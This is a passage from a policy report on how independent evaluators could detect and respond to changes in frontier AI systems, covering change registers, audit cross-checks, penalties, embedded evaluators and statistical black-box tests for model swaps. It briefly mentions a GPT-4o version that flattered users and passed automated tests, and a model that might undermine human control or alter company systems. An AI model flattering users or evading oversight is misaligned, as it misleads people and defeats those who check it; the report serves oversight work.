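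The Commission wrote the one-third test to divide responsibility between companies, and it may work well for that. When the original developer trains its own model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, and the developer's existing duties continue. A regulator who used the one-third figure to decide when a developer needs a new assessment would miss nearly all fine-tuning.

#### Lighter treatment for similar models

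The EU Code of Practice lets a company do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must not create materially different ways for serious harm to happen, and its scores on a set of quick benchmarks must not exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin. The company must also know of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards likely to increase the risk.

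A developer that shows all this can skip the independent outside evaluation and the six-monthly update that the Code otherwise calls for. The approach suits the many small releases developers make, and the developer has to show that a model qualifies.

The main weakness is that the company runs the comparison itself. An IVO should choose the benchmarks and keep some questions secret. It should also avoid tests on which the reference model already scores close to 100%, because a much stronger model would score about the same.

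#### Change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical software that developers keep retraining. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, and two years later the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software.

The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Other significant changes still need the FDA's approval.

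An IVO could approve similar plans for filters. Developers need to update filters quickly when someone finds a way around them, and waiting weeks for a review could leave users exposed to a known attack. A plan might allow the developer to retrain its biology filter every week, as long as each new version lets through no more than 50 of the IVO's 5,000 confidential test requests. If a version failed, the developer would have to restore the previous one and tell the IVO.

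The method is less suitable for new model weights. The maker of a program that looks for tumours in scans can count its errors on that one task, but a general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer may not know in advance what further training will teach it. Plans should therefore cover changes to safeguards and settings, and should expire at the next full assessment so that the IVO can check whether its test requests still resemble real attacks.

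The FRONTIER Act does not mention such plans. The Under Secretary could probably allow them for IVOs under section 3(c), and could say in the section 3(d) criteria that a change within an approved plan does not count as substantial.

### Small changes add up

A rule that compares each version only with the one before it can miss a large change made in small steps. If the limit is a 5% gain in score and a developer ships five updates that each add 4%, none of them triggers a review. But the gains compound (1.04⁵ ≈ 1.22), so the fifth update scores about 22% higher than the version the IVO assessed. If the rule compares every version with the assessed one, the second update triggers a review, because the total gain has reached 8.2%.

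Comparing with a fixed baseline also makes gradual change easier to detect. On the 200-question test described above, a single gain of 4% would raise the score from 50 to 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five such gains would raise it to about 61, which is more than two standard errors above the baseline.

Anthropic's 2025 policy measured the fourfold increase from the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, so two successive doublings would have triggered a new assessment. The current policy compares a new model with every model whose risks Anthropic has analysed publicly, including in a system card. If each release comes with a short analysis in its system card, the baseline moves up each time, and a series of modest gains might never count as significant. The regular Risk Reports reduce this problem, since they cover all public models every three to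 six months.

The EU Code largely avoids this problem because a reference model must generally have gone through the full process itself. If only model A has done so, a company cannot show that B is similar to A and C is similar to B, and then treat C as safe without comparing it with A.

Small changes in different parts of a system can also add up. If a model's success rate at a dangerous task, the share of harmful requests that get past the filter, and the number of people with access each rise by 4.9%, the expected number of successful misuses could rise by about 15%, even though each change is within a 5% limit. At every retest, the IVO should therefore look at everything that has changed since the baseline.

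The criteria also need to specify which assessments reset the baseline. A full reassessment should reset it for the whole system, and a partial one only for the parts it examined. A short retest should not reset anything, or the original problem returns. Developers should have to keep the assessed weights and settings in working order until the next full assessment, because an IVO that adopts a harder test will need to run it on both the old and new systems.

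### From logging to full reassessment

A developer has a reason to deny that a trigger has fired when the consequences are expensive. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this incentive as one justification for Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. Under the old version, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. If most changes lead only to a day of testing, a developer has less to gain from arguing about definitions.

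The response to a change could have four levels. For the smallest changes, the developer records the change and the IVO reads the log later. The second level is a short retest, perhaps a day or two, in which the IVO reruns a fixed set of tests. The third is a partial reassessment, in which the IVO re-examines the conclusions that depended on the part that changed. The fourth is a full reassessment of whether the system as a whole is acceptably safe. If a retest gives a worrying or unclear result, the IVO should move to a partial reassessment.

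A short retest can detect only the changes its tests measure. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o passed the company's automated tests because none of them measured flattery. The IVO should vary some of its tests and read a sample of the model's answers as well as its scores.

The IVO needs a record of which parts of the system each test relied on so it can decide what evidence to reuse. Results remain usable if none of those parts has changed, but evidence that a model can do something stays valid longer than evidence that it cannot. OpenAI's framework treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model. If testers in March failed to get a model to plan a cyberattack, an IVO should not rely on that result in September without trying newer methods, even if the weights are identical.

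The table applies these rules to eight changes. For a planned change that needs a partial or full reassessment, the IVO should finish its work before the change takes effect.

| Change | Response | Reason | Earlier evidence the IVO can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly filter update within an approved plan | Log only | The new version has already passed a test with a fixed limit | All of it |
| New system prompt asking for shorter answers | Short retest | A similar instruction lowered Claude Code's score on one test by 3% | All of it, if the retest gives the same results |
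| Retrained weights under the same name, with a total gain since the baseline below the limit | Short retest | Training can weaken refusals even when it adds little skill | Security and governance reviews, and tests of filters that run separately from the model |
| Looser filter for biology questions | Partial reassessment | The conclusion about biological weapons depended on how much the filter blocked | Tests of the model without filters, and conclusions about other risks |
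| New tool that lets the model operate a computer | Partial reassessment | The model can now carry out steps that it could only describe before | Tests of what the model knows, and tests of filters in ordinary chat |
| A tenth of users start reaching a much stronger model | Full reassessment | An attacker needs only one account that reaches it | Security and governance reviews |
| A much stronger internal model starts doing research without human review | Full reassessment | The public product's filters may not apply, and the model may be able to alter the company's own systems | Security and governance reviews, if they covered the permissions the model will have |
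| Public release of the weights | Full reassessment | Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies | Tests in which someone fine-tuned the model to remove its refusals |

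## How to make developers report changes and check that they did

A rule requiring a partial reassessment when a developer loosens a filter is useful only if the IVO finds out about the change. The FRONTIER Act gives an IVO strong rights to information, but nearly all of them require the IVO to ask first.

### What developers would have to disclose

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO could learn of some changes from documents that developers must produce for other readers. The most useful is the transparency report on a new or substantially modified model, but the IVO can read it only once it is published, which may be on the day the model is released. A developer that releases a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons can send the report to the Under Secretary and delay publication until the first release without such terms. This might apply to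 a cybersecurity model that goes to a few trusted customers first.

Incident reports and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use go to the Under Secretary. An IVO cannot count on getting copies from the government, because the bill tells the Under Secretary to restrict access to "personnel with a specific need to know". The summaries might not help much anyway, because a developer could summarise its risk assessment, as required, without listing its internal models or the dates on which staff began to use them.

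Section 5(e) gives the IVO itself a right to "timely access upon request". If the developer refuses a request, the IVO must describe the limitation in its report, so officials will learn of the refusal. This doesn't alert them to records that the IVO never thought to request.

No clause in the bill requires the developer to tell the IVO about each change. The closest requirement is the developer's written reply to an IVO's report, which covers only the corrections the IVO recommended. A developer can therefore add a tool without telling its IVO and break no rule, unless the change is big enough to need a transparency report. The IVO has to discover such changes itself, although it knows less than the developer about what is planned.

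Congress could fix this with one sentence in section 5(e). Without that sentence, an IVO can make a standing request for records of every change. The developer might argue that "upon request" covers only records that already exist, so the IVO should repeat the request every week.

Section 3(b) lets the Under Secretary set minimum contents for developers' safety frameworks, so the regulations could require every framework to include a promise to notify the IVO of changes. Section 4(a) requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so a large developer that broke the promise would violate section 4 and face its penalties. The same duty would be weaker in the regulations on IVO assessments under section 3(c), because the bill attaches no penalty to a developer's breach of those regulations alone.

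### A change register

Outsiders need to be able to check a developer's promise to report changes. A dated register would allow this if it had an entry for every version of the model weights, system prompt, safeguards, routing rules and tools, and for every internal deployment. The software that releases changes can write most entries automatically. Staff would need to add an explanation only for changes that call for at least a short retest under the criteria in the previous section.

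Here is a sample entry for an invented change to a filter that scores each request for danger and blocks those above a threshold.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 0412 |
| Change | Raises the blocking threshold for biology questions from 0.30 to 0.45 |
| Where it applies | All public products; the internal research version has no such filter |
| Versions | Filter 7.2 replaces 7.1; weights, prompt, routing and tools stay the same |
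| Reason | The old threshold blocked ordinary coursework |
| Expected effect | The filter blocks 97% of dangerous test requests, down from 99% |
| Notice to the IVO | 4 May |
| Planned and actual start | 3 June; 3 June, 14:00 UTC |
| Response | Partial reassessment, which the IVO finished on 1 June |
| Supporting records | Change request, code review, test results, deployment log |
| Old version | Kept in working order until the next full assessment |
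| Approved by | Head of safeguards |

The "expected effect" line is the one to read closely, since three times as many dangerous requests would get through.

Thirty days' notice, as in this entry, would suit changes that need a partial or full reassessment, and a few days would be enough for changes that need only a short retest. Urgent repairs to a safeguard should go ahead at once, with an entry within 24 hours. The register also has to cover changes that nobody planned. When Anthropic's routing began sending some requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, no manager had approved a change that could be registered. An entry for an unplanned change needs both the date it took effect and the date the developer discovered it, and a long gap between the two is worth an auditor's attention.

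The developer should send the IVO a copy of its change log every day and correct mistakes only by adding new entries. Otherwise it could alter old entries months later.

A named senior officer at the developer should sign the register each month to certify that it is complete. The bill requires the IVO's lead assessor to sign every report but does not require a signature from anyone at the developer. By contrast, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. An officer can vouch that they asked each team and that the release software logs every edit, reviewed or not, even though they cannot vouch for an individual edit that bypasses review, like the one made at xAI at 3:15 a.m.

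Developers must also keep old versions so the IVO can retest them. The bill requires developers to keep assessment reports and their supporting materials for five years, but not the models. Storing a model is cheap. One with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which costs about $40 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Keeping an old model runnable is harder, because it may depend on software and chips that the company has since replaced. Each extra copy of the weights could also be stolen, so the developer should hold the copies under its own security and let the IVO test them there.

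### Checking the register against other records

An IVO that only picks entries from the register and checks their accuracy will never find a missing entry. It also has to start from records that the developer keeps for its own purposes and look for the matching entries in the register. Financial auditors do the same when they suspect that a company has left debts out of its accounts.

| Record | Why the developer keeps it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
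|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment logs | To undo a bad release | A version or setting that went live with no entry | Changes that bypass the release software |
| Request logs | To find faults and measure demand | Users who reached a model that the register does not list for them | New weights under an old label |
| Compute records | To share out scarce chips | A large training run, or heavy use of an unlisted internal model | Brief fine-tuning |
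| Code history | To see who changed what, and why | An edited prompt or threshold, with its author and reviewer | Settings stored outside the code |
| Billing | To charge customers and pay suppliers | Paid access to an unlisted model; rented chips with no stated use | Free accounts and most internal use |

Compute records can reveal a large hidden training run but not a small fine-tuning job. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Over six months they supply about 440 million chip-hours. A hidden training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 69 million of those, or 16%, which the developer would find hard to explain. The fine-tuning job in the previous section, at 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, would take a single chip about 42 hours. That is too little to notice in the total, so the IVO has to look for small jobs in the deployment logs, which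 show new weights when they go live.

Checking a random sample of deployments is likely to reveal widespread carelessness in reporting but to miss a single concealed deployment. If 5% of deployments have no entry in the register, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If a developer has hidden one deployment among 1,000, the same sample has about a 6% chance of including it. The IVO should therefore use software to check every line of the deployment log against the register, and have its staff investigate only the mismatches.

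The developer keeps all of these records and could alter them. But it would have to alter several consistently, and some have copies elsewhere. A cloud company knows how many chips it rented out, and customers have their invoices. Proving which version is running requires technical methods that do not rely on the developer's logs.

METR's recent work shows that outsiders can get this kind of material. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute and AI usage to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report relied on existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Those sources are good for judging an argument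 but weaker for finding omissions, because the company helps choose all three.

Interviews are most useful when the IVO chooses whom to interview. It could ask five engineers separately what they released last month, then compare their answers with the register. Engineers who respond to faults at night are especially worth asking, because they make hurried changes and remember them.

Unlike a surprise test of the product, an unannounced visit need not coincide with a hidden change, because the logs go back months. The visit is unannounced so that the developer has no time to tidy the logs or rehearse the staff. "Timely access" may be too slow for this, so the IVO's contract should guarantee read-only access to deployment records within an hour of arrival, on any day.

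### Whistleblowers

Someone at the company nearly always knows about a deliberate omission, but the FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protection. It creates a confidential channel through which any member of the public, including employees, can report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. An unreported change also doesn't count as a critical safety incident unless it has already led to an outcome such as serious harm or loss of control.

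The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the routing software might be the only person who knows that a tenth of users now reach a different model, yet not be covered. The federal bill would probably leave the California law in force, because whistleblowing is not among the subjects on which it bars state rules.

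A better clause would cover every employee and contractor, forbid retaliation for telling the IVO or the Under Secretary about a missing entry, and void any confidentiality agreement that prohibits such reports. It could also reward whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by paying them 10–30% of what it collects in large cases. A tenth of the maximum penalty for a change hidden for 183 days would be $18.3 million, enough to make it risky for a company to let many people know about the change.

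### When reporting pays

Let G be what a developer gains by not reporting a change, p the chance that someone finds out, and F the penalty if they do. If we ignore damage to its reputation, the developer does better by reporting when pF is greater than G.

Suppose that reporting a change would lead to a reassessment and delay a release by two weeks, and that each day of delay costs the developer $2 million. Not reporting the change would then save the developer $28 million. If it hides the change from 2 March until the next report on 1 September, the bill's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day would total $183 million. Reporting would therefore be the less expensive choice if the chance of detection is above 15%.

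The deterrent may be weaker than it looks, because $1 million a day is the maximum penalty. If courts typically imposed a tenth of that, the total would be $18.3 million, and developers would save money by staying silent even if detection were certain. The penalty also grows daily, so quick detection reduces it. A developer caught after 35 days would owe at most $35 million, so reporting would save money only if the chance of detection exceeded 80%. A developer caught within four weeks would break even or come out ahead by staying silent. An IVO that checks the register every month would therefore make concealment cheaper for the developers it catches. A minimum penalty for deliberate concealment would solve this. If the minimum were $100 million, reporting would save money whenever the chance of detection was above 28%, however soon the IVO found the change.

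The penalty also has to apply, and for the most important omission it does not.

| What the developer fails to do | Does the daily penalty apply? |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model | Yes |
| Send a quarterly summary of risks from internal use | Yes |
| Mention a particular model in that summary | Unclear, since the ban on misleading statements covers only transparency reports |
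| Give the IVO records that it has requested | Yes |
| Tell the IVO about a change that it has not asked about | No |
| Notify the IVO as the developer's own framework promises | Yes |
| Include a material fact in its formal response to an IVO's report | Yes |

Where the answer is "no", F is zero, and the developer is better off not reporting a change, however likely it is to be detected. Putting the duty to notify in the developer's framework would change that without new legislation.

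The rules should waive the penalty for accidental changes that a developer reports within 72 hours of discovering them. Otherwise, a developer that discovers a change has gone unregistered for ten days may already owe $10 million, which gives it a good reason to hide the change. The waiver should not cover a developer that avoided looking for changes.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider who works at the company every day might hear about a change before it happens. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and cited the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In November,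 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

The September essay concedes that in Anthropic's risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026). A developer also chooses what to include in a change register and what to omit if no one else can see the records behind it.

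Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, makes the technical case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that outsiders have often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and many depend on the controls around the model. A test of the final version would miss both kinds of risk.

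Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR this kind of access. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

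OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo's team of six, for example, will see "selected" public and unreleased models over four months. That may be enough to study whether those models behave deceptively, but it would not let an IVO check that a register was complete, because a model missing from the register could also be missing from the selection.

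#### Would the company capture them?

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk, go to Friday drinks and find that the staff have become "almost your friends". Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks that METR's staff would often have to recuse themselves under the rules for accountants, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

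The last objection is serious, because companies do decline voluntary checks. Three days before Amodei's essay appeared, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

There is some evidence against the simplest version of the capture argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to the private version of that report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it published that disagreement. One mild disagreement after eleven weeks is weak evidence, since friendships and habits take longer than that to form.

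Capture should matter less for finding changes than for judging risk, because a second person can check the records to see whether, for example, a filter's threshold moved on 3 June. Deciding whether the system is still safe depends much more on judgement, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An IVO could therefore have its embedded staff collect the records and let colleagues who work elsewhere decide what the records mean for the assessment.

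#### Who decides what the public sees

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's earlier terms let Anthropic veto a review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic made no redactions in that case. Under the new terms, Anthropic has no veto and can redact only narrow categories of information agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

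Chiodo thinks a company that, in its first proposal, reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, the law professor who warned of cultural capture, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much is missing, but they have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

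Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. If an engineer mentioned that a filter changed in October and OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could not publish the change until it confirmed it independently, for example in a log. This is another reason to give evaluators the logs.

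The FRONTIER Act would settle part of this dispute by giving the Under Secretary the full report, so redactions would hide evidence from the public but not from the regulator. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule. A simple compromise for changes would go further by publishing the date and category of each important register entry and redacting the detail. Customers could learn a good deal from an entry such as "Biology filter, loosened, 3 June, reassessed", while attackers and competitors would learn very little.

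#### Rotation, money and tenure

Rotation is the usual remedy for auditors who grow too friendly with a company. The seven-year limit for nuclear inspectors is too long for AI, but very short terms waste the months newcomers spend learning the systems. Replacing a third of the team every six months would give each person 18 months on site and always leave someone who remembered the last full assessment.

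Funding is a harder problem. METR received free use of Anthropic's models for its study but no other payment from the company. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Few auditors could finance themselves that way. Anthropic's other large partner is the consulting company Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

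If a levy funded the audits, developers would not directly pay the IVOs that audit them. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a registration fee, though only enough to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could raise the fee and have the Under Secretary pay the IVOs. Congress could also stop developers from choosing the most lenient IVO. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

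The bill requires a very large developer to retain an IVO but does not stop it from replacing one that asks awkward questions. Neither rotation nor a levy would protect an IVO from this. A fixed term of three years, with early dismissal only if the Under Secretary agrees, would answer much of Gyges's objection. The outgoing IVO should also give its copy of the register to its successor, so that a developer could not clear its record by changing IVOs.

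## How to detect a changed model by querying it from outside

The developer writes the change register and keeps most of the records behind it, so an IVO also needs some evidence the developer has not handled. The easiest source is the product itself, because anyone with an account can send it the same questions every day and check whether the answers change.

Asking the model which version it is won't work. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models without a system prompt, and they correctly named their family but not their version. In chat products, the system prompt usually contains the model's name, so a developer could insert the wrong one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave three other companies' models a prompt that said they were Meta's Llama, and the models generally identified themselves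 as Llama.

### The basic procedure

A more reliable check has four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, and fix every setting the user controls, such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words).
2. At the time of the assessment, send each prompt many times through the public product and store the answers as a baseline.
3. Send the same prompts again on a schedule.
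4. Use a statistical test to judge whether the old and new answers could plausibly have come from the same model.

The test is necessary because an unchanged model rarely gives the same answer twice. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most probable word, but its answer can still depend on how many other requests the server is processing. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at this setting to commercial services and to their own copies of the same two models, and the answers never matched exactly.

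The baseline should cover several days and times of day, because server load varies. It should also be larger than the later samples, because a baseline that is unrepresentative by chance distorts every later comparison. The IVO should confirm from the developer's records which version its accounts were reaching when it collected the baseline, since otherwise it may compare later samples with a version that nobody assessed.

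### A two-sample test, step by step

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test that compares two sources using only their text answers. They used 25 prompts, each a 100-character snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages, for the model to continue. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source and cut each answer off at 50 tokens. The sources can be two companies that serve the same model, or one company's service on two dates.

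The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token.
2. Average that count over pairs of old answers (a), pairs of new answers (b), and pairs with one of each (c).
3. Calculate a + b − 2c. If one unchanged model wrote everything, an old and a new answer match about as often as two old ones do, so the result is close to zero.
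4. Shuffle the old and new answers together, deal them into two random piles, and calculate the result again. Do this 1,000 times. The share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Suppose two old answers match at 12 of the 50 positions on average, two new ones also match at 12, and an old and a new one match at nine. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If three of the 1,000 shuffles produce a result of at least 6, the p-value is 0.003, and an auditor who had set the limit at 0.05 or 0.01 would raise an alarm.

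With the limit at 0.05, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% across several kinds of change, including quantisation, which rounds off a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and hidden watermarks in the text. The test detected the mildest rounding, from 32 bits to 16, much less often. It usually distinguished one model from another, but missed about a quarter of swaps between closely related Llama models.

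Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code. After one pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though its prompts came from Wikipedia. An IVO therefore does not have to guess what a developer has retrained its model to do.

In summer 2024, the researchers tried the test on 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) run by nine companies. All served Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave answers that did not match those produced by Meta's weights. Answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could alter the answers. On the most expensive endpoint, a test with the Wikipedia prompts cost $0.14, and tests with longer tasks cost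 less than a dollar each.

An auditor can download the original Llama model and compare the model being tested with it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their leading models, so an outsider can only compare a model's current answers with its earlier ones.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers of well-known models. The models that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini answered mathematics and science questions differently from the official ones. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a model, since the test covers only the prompts the auditor sent.

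### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Some services return the probabilities of the leading candidates for each token they generate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x", asks for one token back and records these probabilities. The probabilities vary from one request to the next, so the method averages several requests and then applies the same shuffling test as before to the old and new results. On small open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. By comparison, an earlier project that ran standard benchmarks on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

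The main obstacle is access to token probabilities. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned them. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic's returned none. A provider can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum output length. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter.

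Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They flagged a change only when the score rose 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they could have missed smaller changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two would not give details.

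*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, from some of the same researchers, that works without probabilities. It uses prompts for which two words are almost exactly equally likely to begin the response. At temperature zero, a model begins its response to an ordinary prompt with the same word every time, even after a tiny change to its weights. When two words are nearly tied, the same change can make a model that used to alternate between them settle on one.

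The auditor can find these "border inputs" simply by sending many short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one first word. The auditor then collects 50 baseline answers to each of five border inputs. Each later check needs only three answers per input.

It uses five prompts because a single prompt would raise false alarms too often. If an unchanged model splits evenly between two words, the chance that three answers to one prompt all start with the same word is one in four. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

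Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on about three quarters of 131 inexpensive endpoints. They had earlier monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The method fails if the service hides the start of the model's reasoning, which seriously limits its use on frontier models. Claude Sonnet, for example, shows only a summary of its reasoning.

Both methods use odd prompts that a provider could learn to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 100 questions from real users and sends each to the service once. It also sends each question 100 times to a trusted copy of the model, scores all the answers by how probable their words are under that copy, and ranks the service's answer among the copy's answers. The ranks spread evenly from 0 to 100% if the two models are the same, and bunch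 together if something has changed.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of traffic answered by a substitute model from none to all. Averaged over those shares, the test's detection rate was 86–90% for a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules and 39–64% for copies rounded to four bits. It mostly missed copies rounded to eight bits. Most outsiders cannot use the test because it requires a trusted copy of the model, but an IVO could if the developer kept the assessed version in working order.

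*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests per check and adds up the evidence from one check to the next. The system detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and eight-bit rounding at the first check after each change. It needed 18 hourly checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

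The table compares the five methods.

| Method | Access | Requests per check | Smallest change caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens (Gao and colleagues) | Text | 250 | One pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, more than half the time | $0.14 per check on an expensive endpoint |
| Token probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues) | Probabilities of the first token | About 10 | One step of fine-tuning | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |
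| Ranks (Zhu and colleagues) | Text, and a trusted copy of the model | 100, plus 10,000 to the copy | One pass of fine-tuning on 500 examples | Cents for the requests, plus a graphics card |
| Accumulated evidence (Leshin and colleagues) | Text | 800 | Temperature lowered by 0.1, after 18 checks | About 10 cents per check |
| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues) | First word, at temperature zero | 15 | One step of fine-tuning, usually | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |

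The 10-cent figure is a rough estimate that assumes 20 input tokens and five output tokens per request, at the GPT-4.1 prices that the two studies by Chauvin's group used. The studies' own annual costs are $2.20 for 15 requests an hour and $0.14 for one request an hour, so their costs per request are similar.

Most of the controlled experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so the sensitivity figures may not carry over to frontier models. The single step was also ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. LoRA, which uses less compute and trains a small add-on, is much harder to detect. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one ordinary step.

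Money is no obstacle to daily testing at these prices. An IVO will spend far more on the staff who investigate the alarms.

### When the answers change but the ability does not

The best-known early study of this kind is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether a number was prime. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 2%, and many people took this as proof that the model had got worse.

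The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always guessed "not prime" would have scored zero. They argued that the new version had mostly switched from one guess to the other. After Chen, Zaharia and Zou added an equal number of composite numbers, the drop in accuracy between versions was smaller, from 84% to 51% rather than down to 2%. That is still a real loss on this task, since 51% is about what guessing would get.

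In another test, the share of GPT-4's code that would run immediately fell from 52% to 10%. The code itself was no worse, but the June version had started to put formatting marks around it, which stopped it from running when pasted in whole.

OpenAI offered the two versions openly under different names, so the study also didn't catch a secret change. The prime-number test detected a change, as a two-sample test would have, but an IVO could not have told from either result whether GPT-4 had become less capable.

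On a set of coding problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. Some pairs gave very different answers but were equally inaccurate, because there are many ways to get a program wrong. Quantisation can also change a model's answers while barely affecting its ability. When Cai and colleagues rounded a large Llama model to eight bits, its score on a standard knowledge test went from 78.2% to 77.8%.

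### How many false alarms to expect

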